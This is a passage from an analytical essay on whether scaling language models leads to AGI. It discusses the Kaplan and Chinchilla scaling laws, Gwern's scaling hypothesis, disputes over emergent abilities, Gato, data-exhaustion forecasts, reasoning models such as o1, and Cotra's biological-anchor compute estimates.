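or a loss about 19 percent lower. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million. These are steeply diminishing returns, and someone could look at the same equation and conclude that scaling was hopeless. The optimists found it encouraging because the returns were so regular. Over the whole range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, which covers eight powers of ten in compute, they saw no sign of the line bending.

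Two other findings supported the case for scale. First, the exact shape of a network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Second, models that did better on text from websites popular on Reddit also did better on books and Wikipedia, which they had not trained on, so the gains were not specific to those websites. But the basic design did matter. The LSTM, an older kind of network, did as well as the Transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Making models bigger worked well partly because the Transformer had already been invented and could use earlier text effectively.

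Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the loss should follow a power law, and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) the reason is still unclear. Without such a theory, it is difficult to know where the equations stop working. They must stop somewhere, because even a perfect predictor can't always know the next word, so the loss can't reach zero.

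"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates where its equations might stop holding. Its equations for data and compute contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, because beyond that point the predicted loss is lower than the available data should allow. By the paper's own account, this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3's training compute was below 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-4 used an estimated 230,000, which is above even the top of that range. The 19 percent figure above therefore comes from extending the equation beyond where the paper expected it to hold.

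### GPT-3 as a test

GPT-3 arrived four months after the scaling laws. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in that study, and ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. If the curves were going to flatten soon, this was a good place to see it. Brown and colleagues had trained a series of eight models of different sizes, and Gwern quotes the line that fits their losses:

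$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Kaplan and colleagues' equation for compute, written the same way, is 2.66 × *C* to the power of −0.050. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the old equation gives a loss of 1.76 and the new one gives 1.73. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because the two teams used different mixes of text and the 1.73 comes from the fitted line, not a direct measurement. Still, the exponent barely changed. An equation based on small models had described a far larger model, which is much better evidence for the equation than a good fit to the data it came from.

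### Gwern's argument

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he began in 2020 soon after GPT-3's release, extends the argument from these curves to AGI. He starts from the fact that the loss was still falling on schedule, which he admits surprised him. He had expected a model of around 100 billion parameters, and the results of several other large models had made him think that the curves were starting to bend and that going further might be hard to justify. He changed his mind about scaling because of GPT-3's results.

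Gwern next argued that a model cannot keep getting better at prediction without learning about the world. Early in training, a model can improve just by learning which letters are common and then how to spell, but later fewer easy gains remain. His example is a sentence about someone called Janelle who eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random will make mistakes that are obvious to any reader, but over a whole text they add less than 0.02 bits per character to the loss, where one bit is the loss from a fifty-fifty guess. Not knowing whether ice cream in a freezer will freeze or melt adds even less. People can predict English with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern put the remaining gap between models and people at more than 0.4 bits. He thought this gap contained most of what we call reasoning and common sense.

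A model might instead lower its loss by memorising. Gwern replies that memorising eventually takes too much space. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to learn addition, but the web contains far more sums than that, so at some point learning to add takes less space. He thinks something similar happened when GPT-3 learned to pick up tasks from examples in the prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. He offers this as his best guess about how large networks work and says the question is heavily debated.

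His remaining premise is that much larger models were affordable. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, and that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million even if nothing got cheaper. Those sums are tiny next to the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, though researchers thought them absurd. GPT-3 also used an old design with well-known flaws, such as the short stretch of text it could process at once, so it could be improved as well as enlarged. He expected someone to scale up by another 100 to 1,000 times.

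If all of this is right, a simple network trained on text will be generally intelligent at some scale, and that scale might be affordable. Gwern does not name a year, and he leaves open whether progress in the 2020s would level off or explode.

Gwern also gives the best objections to his own argument. A model that predicts text as well as a person in every situation must, almost by definition, understand a great deal, but this doesn't show that any real model will predict that well. It might need more text than exists, it might use all its capacity on trivia, or the design might stop improving. Gwern says the argument always felt to him "too much like a magic trick", and that seeing it work won him over. This seems like the right reason to take the argument seriously, but it makes the argument depend much more on GPT-3 and the curves than on the theory. The theory also makes no predictions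 about particular abilities. Gwern says he doesn't know what a larger model would learn and that, as far as he can tell, nobody else does.

He overstated GPT-3's progress when he wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the 1.73 appears to use natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 and the reduction is 25 percent. The error matters because he credited a 50 percent reduction with all of GPT-3's new abilities, then asked what a model might gain from a further 30 percent. With the correct figure, GPT-3 gained those abilities from a smaller improvement, which if anything helps his case.

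The prediction about money proved accurate. GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3 and, by the outside estimate, used about 65 times as much compute. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from 2022, Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent". He was wrong about other things. He later said his most important mistake was predicting that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

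### From loss to test scores

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next token. In his 2020 essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast benchmark scores, which are closer to what people care about. He points out that this requires separate data, because benchmarks test something other than next-token prediction. Brown and colleagues had tested all eight of their models on the same benchmarks, so he could see how scores rose with size and project them to models that did not exist yet.

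GPT-2 and GPT-3 show how loose the connection can be. Gwern collected their results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-3 perplexity | Reduction in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA, with no examples in the prompt | 8.6 | 3.0 | 49% |
| Penn Tree Bank, an older collection of text | 35.7 | 20.5 | 16% |

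On web text the reduction was about 25 percent. The same increase in scale therefore helped three times as much on one test as on another, and no one could have predicted from the scaling law alone which test would improve more. Benchmark scores also usually start at the level a model would reach by guessing and cannot rise above 100 percent, so the curve has to flatten at the top even if the model keeps improving.

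Finnveden's approach has the advantage of being checkable. He added Google's PaLM to his graphs in 2022, and in *PaLM-2 & GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2023) he added two more models, although he knew GPT-4's results on only a few of the benchmarks. Even a perfect projection would predict only scores on those benchmarks. Using it to predict AGI also requires assuming that a system with top scores would be generally intelligent, even though most of the benchmarks test short pieces of text.

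### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues also used the scaling laws to work out how to divide compute between model size and data. They concluded that anyone with ten times as much compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems odd at first, because by their own exponents extra data lowers the loss more than extra parameters do. But the exponent for data comes from models trained repeatedly on a limited text until they stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues found that with plenty of fresh text, a large model learns most of what it can quite early. The way to reach a given loss with the least compute was therefore to train a very large model and stop while its loss was still about 10 percent above where it would have settled.

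Companies built models accordingly. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports that most large models of the next two years were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best balance in three ways, which *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, sets out. They kept the size fixed and varied the number of tokens. They kept the compute fixed and varied the size. And they fitted an equation to all the results:

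$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. All three methods led to about the same conclusion, that a model and its dataset should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should become about 3.2 times larger.

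DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as it had used for Gopher, an earlier model four times the size.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the rule of thumb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Gopher | 280 billion | About 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
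| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, over 7 points more than Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. By that rule, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. But *Chinchilla Scaling* cites later work in which models trained on better data needed fewer tokens per parameter.

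This was partly good news for the optimists. Developers could train a better model for the same money, and it was cheaper to run because it was smaller. The result also removed an obstacle, because the contradiction Kaplan and colleagues had found near 10,000 petaflop/s-days came from adding data too slowly.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter would make the model Gwern had imagined far more expensive. A trillion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 6 times GPT-3's compute, or some $29 million at his estimate of GPT-3's cost, which fits his range. Trained on 20 trillion tokens, the same model needs about 380 times GPT-3's compute, or $1.9 billion. Gwern recognized this and predicted in 2022 that parameter counts would stop growing for a while. But a smaller model could now do the job of a larger one, so a given level of performance cost less. The new worry was the limited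 supply of good text, which matters far more if the data has to grow as fast as the model.

Chinchilla also showed that a scaling curve can fit past models very well and still be a poor guide to building the next one. The earlier experiments were careful, and their forecast that loss would keep falling held up, but their advice on how to build models did not.

### From the curves to AGI

The scaling laws give good reason to expect that a larger Transformer, trained sensibly on more text of the same kind, will predict that text better, by an amount its developers can estimate before they pay for the training. That was more than Brockman could offer Congress in 2018, and it helps explain why companies were willing to spend so much on a single training run.

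The scaling laws predict a model's loss, and AGI does not appear in the equations. To draw a conclusion about AGI from them, one needs to know what loss a model must reach to count as AGI, and to show that a model can reach it before the money or the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues did not claim to know this. They wrote that it would be important to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks, and suggested that smooth progress might hide sudden changes in ability, just as a steady rate of economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it.

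The 19 percent improvement predicted for GPT-4 could be large or small, depending on the lowest possible loss, which nobody knew. It would reduce the loss from 1.73 to about 1.40. If the lowest possible loss were 1.0, that would close 45 percent of the gap, and with a lower minimum the share would be smaller. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* later tried to calculate the compute a transformative AI would need, based on how hard its text is to tell apart from a person's, and describes the result as speculative.

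Gwern made a rougher attempt in a footnote. He guessed from LAMBADA that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, then extended the fitted line until the loss had halved. Reaching that point would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. He calculated that this would happen in 2027 if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, and that if researchers waited for prices to fall instead, the cost would drop to about $1 billion in 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it is certainly fragile, since he could find no source for the human score and the line may flatten long before then. Still, few others on the optimists' side estimated the distance numerically. The increase he projected is about 21 doublings, and GPT-4 was about 6 doublings beyond GPT-3. A reader who accepted his estimate in 2020 would have expected AGI eventually, but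 not by 2023.

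## Whether better prediction brought general ability

Language models' loss can fall predictably for years without showing which tasks the models will be able to do next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of cases in which small models failed and large ones succeeded, and called such abilities emergent. On a typical graph of score against training compute, the score stays near the level of guessing, sometimes while compute grows by several powers of ten, and then rises. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

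| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

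GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected a flaw in the model's design, perhaps that it reads text in only one direction, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM kept the one-way design and passed once it was large enough. An optimist could fairly conclude that a model's failure at one size is only weak evidence that a larger model will fail.

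But size was not the only factor. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where neither GPT-3 nor a Google model with 137 billion parameters had, possibly because it had better training data. Wei and colleagues also warned that some abilities might never emerge, and that others might emerge but stop improving before they became useful.

### The effect of the scoring rule

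*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps in ability mostly come from how researchers mark the answers. For example, if a model gets each digit of a sum's five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a mark requires all five digits, the model earns the mark with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right on average | Chance of getting all five right |
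| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

Between 50 and 90 percent, the average number of correct digits does not even double, while the score on whole answers rises nearly twentyfold. The link to the scaling laws is direct. The loss on one digit is the negative logarithm of *p*, so for an answer of *n* digits

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ digits right}) = p^{\,n} = e^{-n \times \text{loss per digit}}$$

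A smooth fall in loss therefore produces a sharp rise in the score, and the rise is sharper for longer answers. Small test sets make it look sharper still. A model that gets each digit right 20 percent of the time will get about one in 3,000 five-digit answers completely right, so it will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the right-or-wrong marking but added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests, involved two scoring rules.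 One requires an exact match with the correct answer. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise, so on a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 49 to 51 percent takes the score from zero to full marks.

The digits of a sum aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern in their results matched the formula reasonably well. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss was falling at model sizes where the scores had not yet moved. They thought the scoring rule didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' point about multiple-choice marking addresses part of that objection, though perhaps not all of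 it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that some jumps remain even with one-step predictions or continuous measures. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

The dispute matters less to the question of AGI than it seems to, because nobody in it denies that larger models can do things that smaller ones can't. Wei replied, as Quanta Magazine reported, that in arithmetic only the right answer counts, and someone who needs a sum has little use for four correct digits out of five. Forecasting useful ability from loss requires converting success on each step into success on the whole job. This is easy for a sum, because the number of digits is known, but nobody knows how many steps it takes to write a novel or run a laboratory,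 or which mistakes would ruin the work. The same formula also gives a reason for caution about long jobs, since a system that gets 99 percent of steps right will complete a hundred of them without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

### One network, many tasks

A system that has to learn each ability separately does not have general intelligence, however many abilities it has. DeepMind's Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, let researchers test whether learning one task helped with another.

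Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of Gato's training data, then fine-tuned it on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They would have preferred to put a demonstration in the prompt, as with GPT-3, but Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative demonstration. To save compute, they used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million parameters. For comparison, they also fine-tuned networks with the same design that had trained on less varied data or had no prior training.

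| New task | Did earlier training help? |
| --- | --- |
| Swinging a pole upright on a moving cart | Yes, most of all training on everything; images and text alone did not help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Yes, with a small advantage for training on everything; images and text alone made it worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Yes, but data from similar 3D tasks was enough |
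| Boxing, an Atari video game | No; a network with no earlier training seemed to do best |

The pattern is roughly what we would expect if Gato transferred skills mainly between tasks that look alike. Reed and colleagues think transfer to boxing failed because the game's screen looks so different from the rest of the data.

The best case of transfer came from a real robot. In all of Gato's stacking data, a red block went onto a blue one. Reed and colleagues then collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green in under three hours, and fine-tuned the full-size Gato on them and some simulated examples. The fine-tuned model succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Earlier training helped a great deal, but a person who can stack red on blue needs no demonstrations to stack blue on green.

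Gato's breadth also weakened its play on Atari games. It matched or beat the average human on 23 of them, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, and performance on the training tasks did rise with size across the three sizes they tried. But a larger network could have room to learn every task without learning to connect them. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated surroundings, concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from handling all its tasks in one network.

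### "The Game is Over"

De Freitas based his announcement in May 2022 that the game was over on these results. In the same thread, which The Next Web reprinted, he dismissed the idea that AI needed a theory of symbols. He wrote that symbols are tools and that "big nets have no issue creating them and manipulating them". He also appealed to Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods using a lot of computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

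Marcus replied in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, where he named de Freitas's view "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He conceded that the name was not entirely fair, because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. His main complaint was about reliability. He wrote that Gato showed "moments of brilliance coupled with absolute discomprehension". He granted that people make mistakes too, but said that if one of his children made mistakes like these, he would take the child straight to a neurologist. LeCun agreed that something was missing, but according to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, he thought the field did not yet know which fundamental concepts it lacked, whereas Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with reasoning over symbols.

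Gato is weak evidence for de Freitas's conclusion that scaling up the same approach would be enough. It did show that one design can handle text, pictures and robot arms, which was not obvious. But the experiments on new tasks give little reason to think that scaling would produce broad transfer.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a better case for scale in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He noted that people had expected the gains from scaling to stop for about ten years, and that they had kept coming. Marcus accepted that each GPT was better than the last. In the autumn of 2022 he answered that a trend is not a law of nature, and that even Moore's law had not carried computing as far as some people hoped. He then described ways this trend might end. There might not be enough text in the world. There might not be enough computing power either, and he cited a manuscript he was contributing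 to, which estimated that mastering BIG-bench would take over a quarter of US electricity consumption. Or some important task might not improve with scale. His example was understanding hints, such as recognizing that "I wore gloves" means no in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model got 80.6 percent of these right, and for most models size made little difference.

Marcus and Alexander were both extrapolating. Marcus's last point is weak because a critic looking at GPT-3's score on the word-meaning test could have said the same thing about that test shortly before PaLM passed it. Alexander's argument is also weaker than it looks, because a trend can stop even after every earlier prediction that it would stop has failed.

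### Could a Transformer do every kind of thinking?

Other sceptics looked for reasons why scaling would fail in principle. A simple argument for scaling is that answering any question as well as a person takes general intelligence, perfect text prediction would include answering questions, and prediction improves with data and size, so enough data and size will give AGI. But a giant lookup table, which stores every passage it has seen along with whatever came next, satisfies the same premises. Given enough text it would predict as well as anything can, but nobody could collect that much text or build a machine to hold it. The argument for Transformers therefore needs another premise, that they will reach AGI with an obtainable amount of text and computing power.

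It is also unclear how good the predictions have to be. People are bad at guessing the next token, and even the first GPT model seems to have been better at it. If so, predicting the next token as well as people do is not enough for human-level intelligence, and Gwern's attempt to locate AGI at the human level of loss looks even weaker.

Some objections concern the Transformer itself. It passes each token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, before it makes a prediction. A programmer who can't find the mistake in a line of code can keep looking until they find it. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero could also search further when it had more time, but only because its engineers had written the search procedure by hand. A network might learn to imitate such a search, but perhaps too inefficiently for any realistic amount of hardware to make up for it. Sutton's lesson doesn't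 answer these objections, because he observed only that the winning methods tend to be general ones that use a lot of computation, which doesn't mean that every such method wins if given enough of it.

The best answer to this objection is to have the model work through the problem in writing. Every token it produces becomes part of its input, and each one gives it another pass through all its layers. Researchers call this technique chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues report that on mathematical word problems it beat asking for the answer directly only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. The objection therefore applies mainly to models that have to answer at once.

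Jerry Fodor made a more philosophical argument, originally about the human mind. Anyone who can think of a red block on a blue block can also think of a blue block on a red one. Fodor inferred that thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, like the words in a sentence. Sceptics doubt that neural networks learn to represent things this way. They point out that a basic network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd examples will not reliably copy even ones, because it has never seen a number end in 0. Gato's use of 500 demonstrations to adapt to a change of colours fits this doubt quite well.

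Defenders reply that the argument seems to apply to brains too, which are also networks of cells with adjustable connections. The sceptics answer that a brain doesn't start as a blank network and learn everything through small corrections, so it may have a structure that training on text would never find. Defenders can respond that text is so hard to predict that training may force a network to develop recombinable parts. I think neither side can settle this by argument alone. The arguments show that a scaled-up Transformer isn't guaranteed to succeed, but they don't show that it must fail.

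### Running out of text

The supply of text is easier to measure. The Chinchilla results had raised concern that developers would run out of it. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

The forecast softened within two years. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and expected models to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Since the earlier forecast, researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than hand-picked collections, and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest training sets held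 about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, around 2028.

Training a model on the whole stock of text, with its size chosen according to the Chinchilla results, would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 2,500 times outsiders' estimate for GPT-4. The supply of text therefore limited how long developers could keep scaling up the same method, but it did not explain why GPT-4 fell short of AGI in 2023. Villalobos and colleagues thought that text generated by models, data from other fields or more efficient learning might let the scaling continue for longer.

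### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, before the text had run out, news reports said that larger training runs at several companies were producing smaller gains than their developers had hoped for. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and the stage that the scaling laws described. Altman responded to the reports by writing that "there is no wall".

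A plateau in usefulness would not contradict the scaling laws, which had always implied diminishing returns. The companies had not published enough about their largest models for outsiders to tell whether the loss had departed from the predicted curve or had followed it with disappointing gains in usefulness.

By then OpenAI had found another way to use compute. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, its leading model without this training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts such systems in a separate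 class, large reasoning models, and attributes their abilities to larger-scale reinforcement learning combined with search while the model answers.

This use of reinforcement learning addresses two of the earlier worries. The model is no longer limited to one pass through its layers, and it can learn from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers instead of needing ever more human text. It helps less with abilities where success is hard to check. On Hendrycks and colleagues' exam, GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning but no better at storing new memories. The two models differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to reinforcement learning.

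### What counts as scaling

Whether this vindicates the optimists depends on which version of their claim is meant. The strict version, that a larger Transformer trained to predict more text would become an AGI, has not come true. The leading companies had the most money invested in this approach, so it is significant that they also stopped relying on it alone. Marcus was right that it needed additions.

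De Freitas's version has done much better. His broad list of scaling problems also included faster sampling and learning from fresh experience as well as recorded data, so it covers training a model on its own attempts and letting it reason for longer. The improvements since 2024 also came largely from general methods that use more computation, as Sutton would have expected, rather than from a hand-built theory of symbols. But the list is so broad that the claim is hard to refute. If every successful change to training counts as scale, the claim that scale will deliver AGI means little more than that AI research will succeed.

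A fairer test is whether the additions required new principles. Reinforcement learning was decades old, AlphaGo had used it by 2016, and chain-of-thought prompting was in use by 2022. Making them work together on a large language model took real research, but not the kind of conceptual revolution that Marcus and LeCun had said was necessary. Pretraining also mattered, because a model has to solve some problems without reinforcement learning before that training has any successes to strengthen.

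This suggests that the optimists of the early 2020s seem to have been more right about the method than about the timing. Many of the ingredients of later progress already existed when GPT-4 appeared, and faster research might have combined them sooner. But GPT-4 lacked the training that produced o1's gains. Even for systems with that training, it was still unclear by 2026 whether the same methods would produce lasting memory or reliable work over long periods.

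## Forecasts from brain comparisons, base rates and surveys

Even if much of what AGI needs existed by 2023, someone in 2020 could have been right to think that nobody would put it together in time. Forecasters estimated the chance of AGI by comparing computers with the brain, looking at how often very ambitious research succeeds, and asking experts. Nearly all their estimates for the early 2020s were low. The exception is the simplest brain comparison, which seems to put AGI somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

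### Matching the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known early comparisons between computers and the brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the computing power needed to do the work of the retina and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it several years early, but human-level AI did not follow.

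Joe Carlsmith made new estimates of the brain's computing speed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In one method, he estimated how many signals pass between neurons and how many operations it takes to imitate each. In another, like Moravec's, he scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate. His estimates mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, and he thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

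Moravec's forecast went wrong on that proviso. A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that makes it intelligent, and an adult brain has had decades to learn. Open Philanthropy explained that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. A forecast therefore has to include the resources needed for training.

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra made the simplest estimate of that cost. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* describes as roughly Carlsmith's median, a brain performs

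$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

in that time. GPT-3's training took about a third as much, and GPT-4's, by the outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵, about 20 times as much. If machines learned as efficiently as people do, OpenAI could have trained an AGI before the end of 2022.

GPT-3 reached its total training computation with a much smaller system than a brain, trained on far more text than anyone could read. By Cotra's count, a person would need about 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes of experience, to read its 300 billion tokens. Its training used only about 3 × 10¹² FLOP for each of those seconds, one three-hundredth of the brain's rate.

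The uncertainty about the brain's speed also makes the lifetime estimate uncertain. At 10¹³ FLOP a second, a lifetime comes to 10²² FLOP, and training GPT-3 took about thirty times that. At 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, it comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, five times what was used to train GPT-4.

GPT-4 is not an AGI by most definitions, so on the middle estimate a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with 2023 methods. It might have been enough with better methods, because the brain shows that some way of learning is that efficient. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that early-2020s hardware could have supported AGI, but much weaker evidence that anyone would find the right method in time.

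### Why Cotra's estimates were far higher

Cotra wanted to know when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She had in mind world economic growth of around 30 percent a year instead of 3 percent. This standard is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI, because a machine could match a human mind without changing the economy that quickly.

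Cotra doubted that 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough and, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, raised the estimate by a factor of about 1,000. Existing systems needed far more experience than people, and not only in language. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with knowledge built in by evolution, such as a rough sense of faces, objects and physics, which a machine would have to learn. Cotra also drew on comparisons with other technologies, in which artificial devices often cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

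Her other reason was economic. AlphaStar's training had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, and many companies could have paid far more. If a slightly larger run could produce a transformative model, she would have expected some company to have trained one already, or at least to have built something with a massive economic effect. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability she gave to amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷.

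On a logarithmic scale, GPT-4's total lies near the middle of the range she marked down. The argument is reasonable for amounts companies had already tried, but for larger amounts it assumes they knew roughly what a larger run would produce. In July 2020, two months after GPT-3's release, few of them did, and Gwern was complaining that researchers thought it absurd to spend tens of millions of dollars on one model.

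Cotra also gave the lifetime comparison a weight of only 5 percent. She put more on three estimates for a neural network somewhat larger than a brain, which she calculated as

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the computation the model uses for each "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. She set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the brain's rate. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. *K* and *α* describe how much more data existing models need as they get larger. *α* is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many examples.

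*H*, the horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for a skill like running a company, where the results of a decision arrive late. A horizon a million times longer requires a million times as much compute, which helps explain why Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

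The table gives her weights, together with the medians from Epoch AI's summary of her work. All the amounts assume the algorithms of 2020.

| What the estimate starts from | Weight | Median training compute | Multiple of GPT-4's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 500 |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 20% | 10³² FLOP | 5 million |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ FLOP | 50 million |
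| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 1.5 billion |
| Brain-sized network, horizon up to 32 years | 15% | 10³⁷ FLOP | 500 billion |
| All of animal evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 5 quadrillion |
| More than any of these | 10% | – | – |

For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10,000 FLOP a second. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP a second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

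To turn the amounts into dates, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest runs would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's economic output. The result was a chance of about 8 percent before 2030 and 50 percent by 2052.

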